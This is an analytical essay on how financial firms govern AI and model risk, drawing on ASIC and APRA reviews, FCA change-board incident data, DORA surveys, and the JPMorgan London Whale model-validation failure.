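What firms monitor matters as much as how often they monitor it. In many cases, firms compared a model's output with business measures and did not look for harm to consumers. One firm noticed that its model was underestimating the risk of a group of customers, an error that could cost the firm money. It changed the settings, which raised the prices it offered them. It kept using the adjusted model even though later assessments suggested that some of those customers might qualify for a lower price, so the change may have cost them money. ASIC saw no evidence that the firm had considered whether this was consistent with its legal duty to provide services "efficiently, honestly and fairly".

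### Why the ranking doesn't prove that committees work

ASIC clearly regarded centralised governance as better, and its view deserves some weight because it had read a great deal of evidence on how these firms operated. It thought that incomplete inventories, fragmented policies and failure to apply new rules to old models were particularly relevant to firms that took the leveraged and decentralised approach. But its ranking measures how well organised a firm's governance appeared to be. The review did not test whether individual AI models led to good or bad results for consumers, so a firm with excellent policies and a faulty credit model could have ranked near the top.

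The comparison is also partly circular. Having an AI committee was one of the things that marked a firm as mature, so mature firms would tend to have one whether or not the committees caught failures. ASIC's top category also includes having an AI strategy, reporting to the directors and adopting new policies, so any real benefit could have come from any of these measures. And because the category is defined by both AI-specific bodies and central control, the comparison can't separate the effect of having a dedicated body from the effect of centralising authority.

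ASIC selected firms it thought were likely to use AI, and it warns that they did not represent their industries or AI use in general. The case studies are illustrations, not a sample of failures. Two concern credit-default scores that depended on an outside vendor's platform. ASIC withheld the names, so both may involve the same lender.

At the time of the review, none of the 23 firms appeared to have a specific arrangement for customers to challenge a decision that involved AI, although some had accepted the idea in principle. Some firms pointed to their ordinary complaints process, but customers who don't know that AI was involved are unlikely to complain about it. This gap, which the firms with AI committees shared, suggests a limit to what the committees had achieved.

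The ASIC review's strongest conclusion is that firms take a risk when they use an old framework for AI without assessing whether it is adequate, as the black-box lender found. This conclusion is narrower than the review's ranking implies. The review offers much less evidence on whether a firm that has assessed its framework should then set up a committee or improve its existing checks.

### What APRA found at the largest institutions

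About two years later, a second regulator, the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), examined the subject. APRA supervises the financial soundness of banks, insurers and superannuation trustees, the companies that run the country's pension funds. In late 2025 it questioned a selection of the largest. All were adopting AI, and some were trialling or introducing it in loan processing, insurance claims and software engineering. APRA (2026) described the common weaknesses in a letter to the whole industry on 30 April.

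Most of the institutions recognised that existing regulatory standards applied to AI, but few had turned this into working governance. APRA observed a tendency to treat AI as "just another technology", which overlooked bias and how model behaviour can change. The resulting gaps were mostly after launch, where firms had weak controls over monitoring, model changes and the retirement of AI systems.

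APRA had four main criticisms of the assurance work, meaning the checks that tell managers and directors whether controls are effective:

- The work was often fragmented. A single AI system could raise questions of cyber security, privacy, data quality, model risk, purchasing and the fair treatment of customers, which different teams handled separately.
- Firms relied on point-in-time reviews and samples, although the performance of a model can deteriorate between reviews. Few had continuous monitoring that would promptly detect declining accuracy, bias or a failed control.
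- Many risk and internal audit teams lacked the skills and tools to assess AI, especially systems that act autonomously, make automated decisions or help to write code.
- As a result, assurance often came after deployment.

These findings support part of the case for a dedicated body, because APRA found divided checks at large, heavily regulated companies, of the kind that SchianodiCola and Sethaphanich criticise. Programmers using AI can also produce software so quickly that the volume strained the controls on changes and releases, which are among the checks that integrated review depends on.

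APRA nevertheless responded by asking firms to improve and connect their existing checks. It expects "integrated assurance" across cyber security, data governance, model performance, operational resilience, privacy and conduct. It also expects risk and internal audit teams to have the technical ability to assess AI systems independently, and firms to monitor systems continuously, and more intensively for more critical uses. APRA does not ask firms in the letter to set up AI committees. It said in its announcement that it was not proposing additional requirements "at this stage", but in the letter it threatens stronger supervision, and enforcement where appropriate, for firms that fail to control the risks.

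This emphasis makes sense because a committee can collect expertise in one place, but it doesn't teach internal auditors how to examine an AI system. Auditors who can't do that will also struggle to judge whether the committee is effective. A monthly meeting is also not continuous monitoring. APRA found that many boards of directors, too, were still developing the technical knowledge to challenge management on AI, and that they relied too heavily on vendors' presentations and summaries.

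Integrated assurance still requires someone to combine the findings, and APRA does not specify who. Few organisations in the IIA survey had managed this, so it probably won't happen by itself. A central AI office would be an obvious candidate. Some central coordination would also make it easier to meet APRA's other expectations, which include an AI inventory and clear ownership of each system from design to retirement. A firm could therefore adopt a hybrid design, with the central committee that ASIC associated with maturity and the connected checks that APRA wants. The two regulators' preferences are compatible because ASIC was mostly describing who sets the rules and answers for AI, while APRA wants integration in how firms test whether the controls work.

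APRA's letter does not give the number of firms or any case studies, and it describes how common each weakness was with words such as "few" and "many". It also does not record how many of the institutions had AI committees, so the weaknesses could have existed despite those committees or because firms lacked them. APRA published no count of AI failures caught or missed.

Some of the weaknesses closely resembled those in ASIC's cases. Contracts with AI suppliers rarely had specific terms on model updates or on telling the firm about incidents, so the lender whose vendor recalibrated its scores was probably not unusual. Many firms also lacked technical controls to stop staff from using AI tools without approval. They relied mainly on written policies or on finding out afterwards, so staff could be using tools that neither an AI committee nor a privacy team knew to review.

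### Later follow-up

Both regulators still treat the matter as open. In its corporate plan for 2026–27, APRA told firms to expect more frequent and deeper questioning about AI and cyber risks, and to be ready to show how they manage them. A firm may struggle to show this if it can produce only a policy and a list of committee meetings.

The two regulators also held nine joint meetings in June and July 2026 with people from more than 380 financial firms and suppliers. They mostly discussed cyber attacks that use advanced AI, but also touched on stop authority. APRA and ASIC's *Resilience at Frontier AI Speed* (2026) lists questions for directors, including whether the firm has decided before an incident when to shut systems down and who can make that decision. The paper recommends treating this as a priority gap if people would be debating it for the first time during an incident. The black-box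 lender had months to decide what to do with its model, but a firm under attack may have much less time. Requiring a committee to meet first could be dangerous unless someone on duty already has permission to act.

By November 2026, APRA's chair, John Lonsdale, had said that two of the regulator's three concerns about AI had worsened (Wood, 2026, *Regulator says AI threat has worsened and governance still lags*). In 2027, APRA will for the first time include disruption caused by AI in a stress test (Recamara, 2026, *APRA warns AI and technology dependencies are reshaping financial system risks*). Stress tests examine whether the financial system could withstand a severe shock, so this one is unlikely to show which review process would have caught a faulty credit model.

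ASIC's next project is more relevant to that question. In its August corporate plan, ASIC (2026) promised to monitor harms and risks to consumers from banks' growing use of AI, and iTnews' *ASIC to review banking sector AI use and customer impacts* reports that the regulator will concentrate on emerging uses. ASIC expects most of the work in that part of the plan to take more than a year. If it compares the harm it finds with how each bank reviewed the system, it could provide the evidence on outcomes that the 2024 review lacked.

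## Boards that approve software changes: incident data from a million changes

IT departments have run change advisory boards for decades, and they usually record what goes wrong afterwards, unlike most of the AI boards in Hadley's study. On these boards, managers and specialists assess, authorise and schedule changes to a company's live computer systems. Suppose the insurer's engineers want to move the chatbot to the vendor's new model. They file a ticket that describes the change, the tests they have run and how they would reverse it. The board rejects the ticket, asks for more work, or approves it and gives the engineers a time to make the change.

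An AI review board works much like a change board. Its members sit outside the project, rely largely on what the project team writes down, and decide once, before launch. But change boards are part of the ordinary release process, so a company that chose integrated review would probably send its AI systems through one. The record of change boards is therefore evidence about central committees that approve or block releases, which either design can include.

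### A regulator's count of changes and incidents

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) regulates how financial firms in the UK treat their customers. The FCA's *Implementing Technology Change* (2021) analyses more than a million changes that firms made to their live systems in 2019. Twenty-three firms, split almost evenly between wholesale finance, retail finance and insurance, each supplied data on 18 measures, and four more provided their complete logs of changes and incidents.

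On average, 1.6% of changes led to an incident. The FCA defines an incident as an unplanned interruption to an IT service, a drop in its quality, or the failure of a component that has not yet affected the service. Customers could notice 14% of these incidents. The average firm made 35,000 changes in the year, so it had about 80 customer-facing incidents. Failed changes caused 24% of the incidents that firms rated high severity.

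Standard changes are low-risk and pre-approved. Major changes are those the firm considers high-risk or high-impact, and they usually need approval from both management and the board. The firms made nearly 68,000 major changes, which led to 2,600 incidents. This failure rate of 3.8% was more than twice the rate for all changes. The boards approved over 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and at some firms the board rejected no changes all year.

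This led the FCA to question whether the boards were an effective check. It suggested that many of them did "flight control", meaning they coordinated changes without testing whether each one was sound. That is plausible, because the 68,000 major changes across the sample come to at least ten per firm every working day. Osborne Clarke, a law firm, went further and described a tendency to rubber-stamp. It also suspected that the directors who told the FCA they were confident about assessing risks had overrated their ability. Another law firm, Morgan Lewis (2021), took the figure as a reason to make better use of the boards and review risks more thoroughly.

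### What a 90% approval rate can reveal

These readings treat a high approval rate as a sign of weak review. The FCA's figures make it possible to check that against the catch rate, the share of failures that an organisation blocks or finds in time. To simplify, the calculation assumes that every major change went through a board, the boards approved exactly 90%, a rejection was final, and each incident came from a different change. The 68,000 changes that went ahead would then be 90% of about 75,600 proposals, so the boards would have rejected about 7,600.

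The 2,600 incidents are the failures that the boards missed. The unknown quantity is q, the proportion of rejected changes that would have failed if the firms had gone ahead with them. The boards' catch rate is:

C = 7,556q / (7,556q + 2,600)

| Rejected changes that would have failed (q) | Failures blocked | Sound changes rejected | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 7,600 | 0% |
| 3.8% | 290 | 7,300 | 10% |
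| 20% | 1,500 | 6,000 | 37% |
| 34% | 2,600 | 5,000 | 50% |
| 100% | 7,600 | 0 | 74% |

The FCA's data are consistent with every row. In the first row, the boards did worse than chance, which could happen if they rejected unfamiliar changes that engineers had tested carefully and approved familiar ones that nobody had tested. In the second row, the boards did no better than chance. Rejected changes would have failed as often as approved ones, so a board that rejected a tenth of proposals would have caught a tenth of the failures. In the last row, every rejected change would have failed.

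The approval rate limits the share of failures a board could have caught, because a board can't block more failures than changes. With the same number of incidents, boards that approved 95% of proposals could have caught at most 58% of failures, and boards that approved 99% could have caught at most 21%. The FCA gives the rate only as "over 90%", so the true limit could be well below 74%.

But even that limit applies only to outright rejections. Suppose a board member asks how the engineers would reverse a change to the payments system. The engineers try it, discover that they can't, fix the problem and return the following week. The board then approves the change, and its approval rate stays at 100% although it has prevented a failure. A board that rejected nothing may have got problems fixed before the vote or may have caught none, and the FCA's figures don't show which.

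A firm could test how well its board identifies bad changes, at moderate cost, by running fifty rejected changes in a copy of its live systems and counting how many fail. Two failures would suggest that the board chose no better than chance, while 17 would put its catch rate near 50%. The result would tend to understate the board's value because a test copy won't reproduce every fault, but it would be far more informative than the approval rate. An AI board could run the same test on the systems it rejects, if enough of them have been built.

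These catch rates also cover the boards alone. A firm's overall rate would be higher, because its engineers presumably found some of the 2,600 faults before they did any harm. The FCA does not record who found each fault, or how many incidents from major changes reached customers.

### Were the boards to blame for the higher failure rate?

Board review may have been useful despite the 3.8% failure rate. These changes were riskier to begin with, since firms classed them as major because they expected trouble. People from the firms told the FCA that major changes failed more often because they were complex and hard to break into smaller pieces. Nobody observed how often the same changes would have failed without a board. If the boards had chosen at random, the failure rate without them would also have been 3.8%. If every change they rejected would have failed, it would have been about 13%,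 and the boards would have prevented nearly three-quarters of the failures.

Only 1.5% of emergency changes led to a new incident, although firms rush these through with less scrutiny, often to repair something that has already broken. This low rate may not mean that firms could do without much of the scrutiny. The FCA points out that an incident is often already open when engineers make an emergency change, so a failed repair may not count as a new one. It also considered whether people are more careful in an emergency.

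Boards may also prevent failures by prompting people to improve or delay changes before submitting them. An engineer who expects awkward questions about testing will test more, and a manager with a half-finished project may wait a month. A count of rejections would miss these effects, and the approval rate would rise because the submitted proposals would be better. This is a reasonable defence of a board that approves nearly everything, but it is difficult to test. It also weakens the longer the board goes without rejecting anything, since engineers soon learn whether they have any reason to worry.

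### Governance that went with fewer incidents

The FCA did find that some kinds of oversight were associated with better results. It scored each firm on how many incidents its changes caused, how severe they were, how long they lasted and whether customers could notice them, then looked for what the better-scoring firms had in common. Firms whose governance arrangements for technology change had been in place for more than a year had proportionally fewer incidents than firms with newer ones. Firms that managed risk as part of everyday project work also had proportionally fewer incidents than firms that did so occasionally or at set intervals. The better-scoring firms also drew on a wide range of technical and business knowledge and made smaller, more frequent releases. The FCA made the success of firms with strong governance and risk management a main message of its publicity for the review.

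The result on everyday risk management is encouraging for integrated review and suggests that the occasional assessments typical of a board miss something. The result on long-standing governance is harder to interpret. Experience may help, but firms are also likely to replace their arrangements after a terrible year, which would make new arrangements look bad. Most of the firms had changed theirs within the previous year. With 23 firms, a few unusual ones could also affect the pattern. "Governance arrangements" covers much more than the change board, so this finding doesn't answer the FCA's doubts about the boards.

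### Surveys of software teams

The most influential case against change boards comes from DORA (DevOps Research and Assessment), a research programme at Google Cloud. DevOps means bringing together the people who write software and the people who run it. For *Accelerate State of DevOps* (2019), DORA used a survey to test whether external approval made releases safer and found no evidence that it did.

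Almost 1,000 people answered the survey, most of them engineers or managers, with 38% working in the technology industry and 12% in financial services. DORA advertised it through mailing lists and social media and asked people to pass it on (snowball sampling). DORA acknowledges that this probably limited the sample to organisations that already knew about DevOps. The stated margin of error of 3% is too small because it assumes a random sample.

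According to DORA's *Survey Questions*, respondents rated how strongly they agreed with statements including that an external body, such as a change approval board or a manager, must approve production changes before release. Another statement was that a senior manager must approve all significant changes. The results therefore cover approval by anyone outside the team and do not distinguish a committee of specialists from a single executive.

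People whose organisations had this kind of process were 2.6 times more likely to be "low performers". This is weaker evidence against the boards than it sounds, because DORA grouped teams by four measures: how often they release, how long a change takes to go live, how quickly they restore service after a failure, and what share of changes fail. Waiting for a board almost by definition delays changes and probably makes releases less frequent, so a slow board could make a team a low performer without causing any extra failures.

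For safety, the important measure is the share of changes that fail. DORA asked what percentage of changes degraded the service and then needed a fix, and sorted the answers into six bands. The lowest band, 0–15%, includes both of the FCA's failure rates, 1.6% and 3.8%. The survey can separate teams whose releases often fail (the median low performer was in the 46–60% band) from everyone else, but it can't detect the improvement that a bank would hope to get from a board. A board that cut a bank's failure rate from 4% to 2% would prevent half of the failures, but the bank would stay in the same band.

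DORA also proposed that approval could make things worse. When every release has to wait for a committee, engineers save up their changes and release them together, and a large batch is more likely to fail and harder to repair. The survey data supported this explanation, and the FCA's finding about small, frequent releases fits it too. But the survey shows only a correlation at one point in time, and companies with unreliable software may have added approvals in response, as DORA says organisations often do after failed releases.

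Forsgren, Humble and Kim reported similar results in *Accelerate*, a book based on earlier DORA surveys. External approval was correlated with slower delivery and slower recovery, but not with the share of changes that failed. They concluded that external approval was worse than having no approval process, which their evidence supports for speed but not for safety. According to *Management Practices for Software*, a set of notes on the book, requiring approval only for high-risk changes, the arrangement most like a hybrid design, had no significant correlation with performance.

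A separate survey, Puppet and CircleCI's *2020 State of DevOps Report* (2020), found that firms with very rigid approvals were nine times more likely to have a highly inefficient change process. Both companies sell tools that automate software delivery, and the finding again concerns speed. In the FCA's incident data, however, firms that did more of their development using DevOps had a slightly higher failure rate, though the FCA considered the sample too small for a firm conclusion.

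DORA's current advice still rests on the 2019 survey. It recommends that a colleague on the same team review each change as part of writing the code, and that automated tests and monitoring catch what the colleague misses. Because people still can't approve their own changes, this satisfies the rule in many regulated industries that no one person should control a change from start to finish. DORA's main objection to boards is that people so far from a change may not understand its consequences. It would keep the board for coordinating teams, improving the process and deciding important trade-offs, such as whether to launch early and accept more risk. This role resembles that of the central office in a hybrid design, except that the board would not approve individual changes.

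### When AI writes the code

Peer review depends on colleagues having time to read each other's work, and AI has made that harder. Baolin and Harvey's *Balancing AI tensions* analysed 1,110 written comments from Google software engineers in the third quarter of 2025. The engineers wrote code faster but spent much of the time they saved on checking it. Work also shifted from authors to reviewers, because an author can now generate a very large change in minutes but a colleague still has to read every line.

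DORA has not responded by recommending a return to boards. Baolin and Harvey suggest smaller changes and automatic feedback to the author before a human reviewer sees the code. They also suggest asking what the review step is for and whether other techniques could serve part of that purpose. DORA's *The ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026) warns that testing and change approval must be able to handle the extra volume. For budget planning, its sample calculator assumes that the change failure rate rises from 5% to 6% after a company adopts AI. InfoQ (2026) reports this as a downtime cost of $344,000, but the rise is not a measured effect.

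DORA argues more broadly that AI amplifies a team's existing strengths and weaknesses. According to Google Cloud's (2025) summary of the evidence, more changes lead to instability where teams lack strong automated testing and fast feedback. Faros' *AI Engineering Report 2026* (2026) disputes that good foundations offer much protection. It uses activity data from companies' development tools and describes quality as falling at every stage after the code is written. Faros sells software for analysing engineering work, so it has a commercial interest in the problem.

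Peer review can become box-ticking as easily as board review can. DX (2026), another company that sells engineering measurements, reports that AI now writes more than half of the code that teams accept, and that the average proposed change has grown from 42 lines to 72. Reviewers are more likely to rubber-stamp a large change. In October 2026, *AI-generated changes create review bottlenecks in software delivery* (Pogorelec, 2026) also reported growing pressure on reviews.

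The automated checks seem to be working better. *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (Confident Commit, 2026) used data from more than 22 million automated build and test runs in August 2026. The success rate on teams' main versions of their code had recovered from a five-year low, and teams repaired failures sooner. But starting changes had become much easier than reviewing and combining them, and unfinished work had grown. Companies that plan to rely on integrated review for their AI systems should therefore check whether the people in their release process still have time to review changes. APRA's observation that AI coding was straining release controls points to the same problem.

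### Applying this to AI systems

The same arithmetic applies to an AI board. An approval rate of 98% limits how many failures the board can have caught by rejecting proposals, but it doesn't show how many it did catch. Both kinds of board also depend on people judging correctly which cases need review. *Moving Faster by Not Breaking Things*, by Sheehy and Reed, describes a major outage that followed a change whose author had written "Minor change, no review needed". A project manager who calls the insurer's chatbot a search tool is making the same judgement, perhaps just as sincerely.

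Sheehy and Reed propose limiting the damage when a fault gets past every reviewer. One common method is to send a small share of traffic, perhaps 10%, to the new version first and increase that share as confidence grows. The insurer could introduce the vendor's new model this way, as long as it knew the vendor was changing the model. Most firms in the FCA's review did not track changes by outside suppliers, even though changes caused 22% of the incidents at those suppliers.

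The evidence applies less well to harms other than outages. People notice a crashed payments system within minutes, and engineers can usually trace the crash to a particular change. But usually nobody opens an incident ticket when a chatbot wrongly says a policy covers floods or a credit model is unfair to one group of applicants. An AI board that used the FCA's method and counted only recorded incidents would miss most such harm.

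A change board also acts only when somebody proposes a change. An AI model can become less accurate while its code stays the same, because its users or the world have changed, and the board would not receive a ticket. Engineers can reverse a faulty software change, but restoring the previous version of a credit model does not give loans to the people the faulty version refused.

Outside reviewers may have more to add when the change involves AI. A teammate is often the best person to find a mistake in ordinary code, but may know nothing about discrimination law or the wording of a flood exclusion. DORA's results are therefore weak evidence against having a compliance officer or fairness specialist review AI systems. DORA's objection to reviewers who are too far from the work still applies, though, and a specialist who reads only a form may miss as much as a change board does.

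Finally, AI boards have far fewer cases to learn from. The firms in the FCA's sample each made thousands of major changes in a year. If an AI board approved 200 systems in a year and 3.8% of them failed, there would be about eight failures, and a drop of two or three the next year could be luck rather than better review.

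## Independent model review in US banks and JPMorgan's 2012 trading loss

Change boards decide mostly from what a project team has written down. Large banks also employ model risk management reviewers, who are supposed to test a system themselves before they approve it. For fifteen years, the standard description of their job in the United States was *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), from the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. Bankers call it SR 11-7, after the number of the Federal Reserve's letter.

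The two finance boards in Hadley's study showed that model review has features of both designs. The reviewers are specialists who work separately from the model builders, but they belong to the bank's ordinary risk system and review all kinds of models, most of which are not AI.

### Model risk management under SR 11-7

The two agencies defined a model as a method that applies statistics, economics, finance or mathematics to data to produce numerical estimates. A model had three parts: the inputs, the calculation and the reports that present the results to the business. A method based on expert opinion also counted, provided the result was a number.

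A model can cause harm because it contains an error or because it is sound but used for the wrong purpose. For example, a model that predicts defaults well among salaried borrowers may predict them poorly when a bank starts lending to the self-employed.

The process starts with the inventory. Each business line may keep its own list of models, but one named party should maintain a list for the whole firm, covering models in use, in development and recently retired. Each entry records the model's purpose, any restrictions on its use, whether it is working properly, who built and validated it, and when the next validation is due. Internal auditors check that the list is complete. This check might have helped the Australian firm that found gaps in its register only when ASIC asked for a list.

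Developers then test the model's accuracy and stability, try extreme inputs and unusual market conditions, and record where it performs badly. They also document the design in enough detail for someone unfamiliar with the model to understand how it works and what its limits are.

The next stage is validation, which people who neither built the model nor use it should generally carry out. They should have no stake in whether it passes. Developers may do some of the work, but an independent reviewer has to examine it critically and do further tests. For a model that predicts loan defaults, the three main elements of validation would work roughly as follows:

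- **Conceptual soundness.** The validator examines the theory, the choice of variables and the data, and asks whether past borrowers resemble the people now applying.
- **Ongoing monitoring.** Staff check that the data feeds and the code still work as designed. They also compare the model's scores with another source, such as a credit bureau's. A large difference doesn't prove that the model is wrong, but somebody has to investigate it.
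- **Outcomes analysis.** The validator compares predictions with what happened. Suppose the model predicted that 3% of 10,000 borrowers would default, and 450 did so instead of 300. If borrowers defaulted independently of one another, chance would typically move the total by only about 17, so the validator would look for another cause, such as a recession or a fault in the model.

If validation uncovers significant deficiencies, the bank should fix them before using the model, or use it only under very tight constraints. After launch, the bank reviews each model at least once a year and validates it again after any material change. The same principles apply to models bought from a vendor, though a bank that can't see the vendor's code may have to rely more on varying the inputs, comparing the results with other models and tracking its own outcomes.

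The agencies called the guiding principle "effective challenge", meaning critical review by people with the competence to find a model's weaknesses, the independence to point them out and the influence to get the model or its use changed. They suggested judging that influence by looking for cases where validation had led to a change.

The division of duties resembles the three lines of defence. A model's owner in the business unit must make sure the model has been validated, and internal audit checks the whole arrangement without repeating the validation. Risk-control staff manage the independent review and should have the authority to restrict a model's use, which gives them more power than the purely advisory boards in Hadley's study.

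### Why the trading unit wanted a new model

JPMorgan Chase had a review group of this kind when it lost about $6 billion on credit derivatives in 2012. The losses arose in its Chief Investment Office (CIO), which invested deposits the bank had not lent out. Traders in the CIO's London office held contracts whose value depended on the risk that companies would default. Their positions were so large that other traders nicknamed one of them, Bruno Iksil, the London Whale. A task force of the bank's own managers reported on the losses in January 2013, and the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published a longer report that March.

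The model at issue calculated value-at-risk (VaR), an estimate of how much a portfolio could lose over a given period at a given confidence level. JPMorgan used one day and 95%, so a portfolio with a VaR of $100 million should lose more than that on about one trading day in twenty. VaR doesn't show how much more it could lose on those days.

According to the Senate report, JPMorgan exceeded its bank-wide VaR limit of $125 million for several days in January 2012, mainly because of the CIO's portfolio. The bank's chief executive and chief risk officer approved a temporary increase to $140 million. JPMorgan Chase's *CIO Task Force Update* (2012), a set of slides published that July, explains that the bank raised the limit because it expected a new model to produce a lower VaR.

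The CIO had reasons for wanting a new model besides the limit. International capital rules were changing, and the task force found that the trader who commissioned the new model, the specialist who built it and the CIO's market-risk staff all thought the old one overstated the risk. They may have believed this sincerely, but SR 11-7, then less than a year old, warned that people who use a model are less likely to challenge a result that works to their advantage. The specialist reported to the trader and had never built a VaR model.

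### The review and its condition

JPMorgan's Model Review Group had to approve the new model before the CIO could use it. JPMorgan Chase described the group as independent, and formally it was, since the CIO did not run it. The task force still criticised how the group tested the model. The group required only limited back-testing, the comparison of past forecasts with actual gains and losses, because the CIO lacked the data for more. It also did not compare the new model's results with the old model's, because the reviewers reasoned that the new model was more sophisticated and should therefore be more accurate.

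That reasoning assumed what the review was supposed to establish. SR 11-7 recommended running an original model and its adjusted version in parallel and checking both against actual outcomes. Comparing the two models on even one day's positions would have shown the reviewers a very large difference. They might still have judged the new figure better, but they would have had to explain the difference first.

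Business Insider's *How The London Whale Debacle Is Partly The Result Of An Error* quotes the task force's account that staff had to run the model by copying and pasting data by hand from one Excel spreadsheet to another. CFO, a magazine for finance executives, reported that the Model Review Group had noticed the CIO's plan to run the model this way and called the process "error prone". SR 11-7 had already warned that spreadsheets and other tools built by their users were particularly prone to model risk.

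The trader was in a hurry, and on 23 January he emailed the specialist to "keep the pressure on our friends in Model Validation". The task force found some evidence that this pressure sped up the review and may have made the reviewers more willing to overlook the operational flaws. The reviewers allowed the CIO to start using the model on 30 January.

The approval came with an action plan that required the CIO to automate the calculation. According to the task force, the reviewers had no basis for thinking that the CIO could do this in the time allowed, and neither they nor the CIO's risk staff checked whether it had. The CIO had not automated the calculation, and it continued to calculate its VaR by copying and pasting for more than three months.

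Nobody made sure the model was automated, although the bank had assigned the task to a department in writing. The traders had little reason to spend money on automating a model that already gave them the lower figure they wanted. The reviewers had the expertise to see the danger, but they treated their job as finished once they had approved the model. SR 11-7 offered a remedy for a similar problem, in which control staff make a temporary exception to the usual validation. Under that guidance, the bank should set timelines for completing the work and limit the model's use in the meantime. If JPMorgan had set its approval to expire at the end of February unless someone demonstrated the automated version, the CIO would have had to finish the work or go back to the old model.

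### The spreadsheet error

The new model appeared to halve the CIO's VaR, from $132 million to $66 million according to the Senate report. The bank as a whole was no longer over its limit.

One of the faults that the bank later found was an error in arithmetic. To estimate how volatile the portfolio was, the spreadsheet calculated the relative change in certain rates, including hazard rates, which measure how likely a company is to default. The Baseline Scenario's *The Importance of Excel* (2013) quotes the task force's explanation of the error. The specialist had meant to divide the difference between the new and old rates by their average, but the spreadsheet divided it by their sum:

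Intended: r = (new − old) / ((new + old) / 2)

Calculated: (new − old) / (new + old) = r / 2

If a rate rose from 2.0% to 2.2%, the spreadsheet should have divided the change by the average of the two rates, giving 0.2/2.1, or about 9.5%. It divided by their sum instead, giving 0.2/4.2, or about 4.8%. Because the sum of two numbers is twice their average, the error halved every calculated change and the measured volatility of those rates.

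This error may not fully explain why the VaR halved. The task force thought the error had probably lowered the VaR, but could not tell by how much or when it had entered the spreadsheet. The new model also used a different method from the old one, which would have changed the result even without any errors.

The Model Review Group re-examined the model only after the portfolio had begun to lose a lot of money. It discovered that nobody had automated the model and found several other errors, including the faulty division. When JPMorgan announced the losses on 10 May, it also said that it had returned to the old model, and it restated the CIO's average VaR for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million.

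The bank's own reviewers therefore found the error, but too late for it to count towards the catch rate. They had noticed the manual spreadsheets before approval, but that doesn't count as a catch either, because they neither blocked the model nor made sure that anyone fixed the problem.

Continuous monitoring might have found the fault sooner. If daily gains and losses follow a normal distribution, losses will exceed a correct 95% VaR on 5% of days and half that figure on about 20% of days. Over 40 trading days, that means about eight excesses instead of two. Anyone who counted them in February and March would have had good reason to re-examine the model by early April.

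This calculation may be too optimistic for JPMorgan because the count depends on accurate daily valuations. The bank later cut its reported first-quarter income by $459 million after losing confidence in how the traders had valued the portfolio. If traders understate their losses, even a good back-test will show too few excesses.

The error was also harder to notice because it made the risk look too low. James Kwak, a law professor, pointed out in the Baseline Scenario article that a bank will react to a spreadsheet error that overstates its risk, but can run into trouble when the error understates it. If the spreadsheet had doubled the VaR, the traders would probably have found the mistake within days.

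### The model's share of the blame

The argument over the model began as soon as JPMorgan announced the losses, then about $2 billion. *Risk.net*'s *JP Morgan’s ‘London whale’ losses spark VAR debate* reported that some experts thought VaR was not to blame, while others thought it had contributed to the losses.

People chose the trades, not the model. According to the Senate report, the portfolio roughly tripled in the first quarter of 2012, from $51 billion to $157 billion in net notional value, which is the face value of the contracts and not the amount at stake. In its July slides, JPMorgan Chase called the CIO's judgement, execution and escalation of problems poor, and acknowledged that scrutiny of the unit had not kept up with its activities. Even a correct VaR of $130 million would not have shown that the portfolio could lose $6 billion over several months, because a one-day measure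 isn't designed to estimate losses over longer periods.

The faulty model removed a constraint just as it had started to matter. Under the old model, the traders would have had to shrink the portfolio or keep asking senior executives for a higher limit, but the new one let them add to their positions without asking. It is hard to know how the executives would have answered, because they had already raised the limit once, in January, when the old model was still in use and the warning was accurate.

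The bank's response to other warnings suggests that a correct VaR might not have been enough. The Senate subcommittee counted more than 330 breaches of the portfolio's risk limits between January and the end of April. In late February, a separate measure that JPMorgan calculated for its capital requirements indicated that the portfolio could lose $6.3 billion over a year. The estimate turned out to be close to the actual loss, but a senior risk manager at the CIO dismissed the results as "garbage". He had some reason for doubt because the measure was new, but the bank had readily accepted a new VaR model that gave a more convenient answer.

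The people who should have challenged the traders were also in a weak position. According to CFO, the task force found that the CIO's risk committee met infrequently and that some of the unit's risk managers did not consider themselves independent enough to question its practices. The CIO appointed a new chief risk officer early in 2012, so he was learning the job while the traders built up the positions. These managers worked inside the unit they oversaw, as supporters of integrated review often recommend, so they could see the trades, but they lacked the standing to stop them.

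One limit did eventually work. *JPMorgan Chase London Whale C* (Metrick, 2019), a Yale teaching case, describes how the head of the CIO learned on 23 March that the portfolio had breached a limit on what it could lose if credit spreads (the extra interest that investors demand for the risk of default) widened by 10%. She had the authority to halt trading, and she ordered the traders to stop immediately, before the first newspaper stories about the trades appeared in April.

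But the losses continued after trading stopped, because the bank still owned the positions, which were too large to sell quickly. According to the Senate report, the portfolio had recorded losses of about $719 million for the first quarter, so most of the eventual $6 billion came after the halt. An order to stop is much more useful when the damage comes from what a system does next, as with a chatbot that gives wrong answers, than when it comes from commitments already made.

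On this evidence, the spreadsheet error and the inadequate model review both contributed to the loss, but probably neither was the main cause. A better review would have corrected one risk figure, but executives might have ignored it as they did the others.

JPMorgan had a separate group of experts review the model. The group correctly identified a weakness before launch, but the model went live anyway. This is a strong counterexample to the idea that such a group is enough, although one published failure is little evidence of how well the group usually performed. An AI board that approves the insurer's chatbot "subject to" daily sampling of its answers could fail in the same way.

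In January 2013, the Federal Reserve and the OCC each imposed a consent order, a binding agreement to correct specified problems. JPMorgan Chase told investors that many of the required actions matched recommendations from its task force and a committee of its directors, and that it had already completed some of them.

### Do banks with stronger risk functions lose less?

Broader studies have examined the strength of the whole risk function, which includes model review. The best known, *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013) by the economists Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli, followed large US bank holding companies from 1995 to 2010. It used an index to measure how strong and independent each bank's risk management was. The index covered whether the bank had a chief risk officer, whether that officer was a senior executive and among the five best paid, and how the officer's pay compared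 with the chief executive's. It also covered how often the directors' risk committee met and whether its independent members had banking experience.

Banks that scored higher before the financial crisis had fewer bad loans, better profits and better share returns during it. They also had lower tail risk, measured as the average fall in a bank's shares on the worst 5% of trading days in a year. Over the whole period, a higher score in one year was associated with lower tail risk and a higher return on assets in the next.

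A second study, *Risk Management, Corporate Governance, and Bank Performance in the Financial Crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012), found that US banks did better in 2007 and 2008 if the chief risk officer reported directly to the board instead of to the chief executive. Many of the usual indicators of good corporate governance, such as the independence of the directors, did not predict better results.

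Both findings are consistent with the agencies' emphasis on influence. A risk officer who earns nearly as much as the chief executive, or who can go straight to the directors, can more easily refuse a trader's request. At JPMorgan, the CIO's risk managers seem to have lacked that standing.

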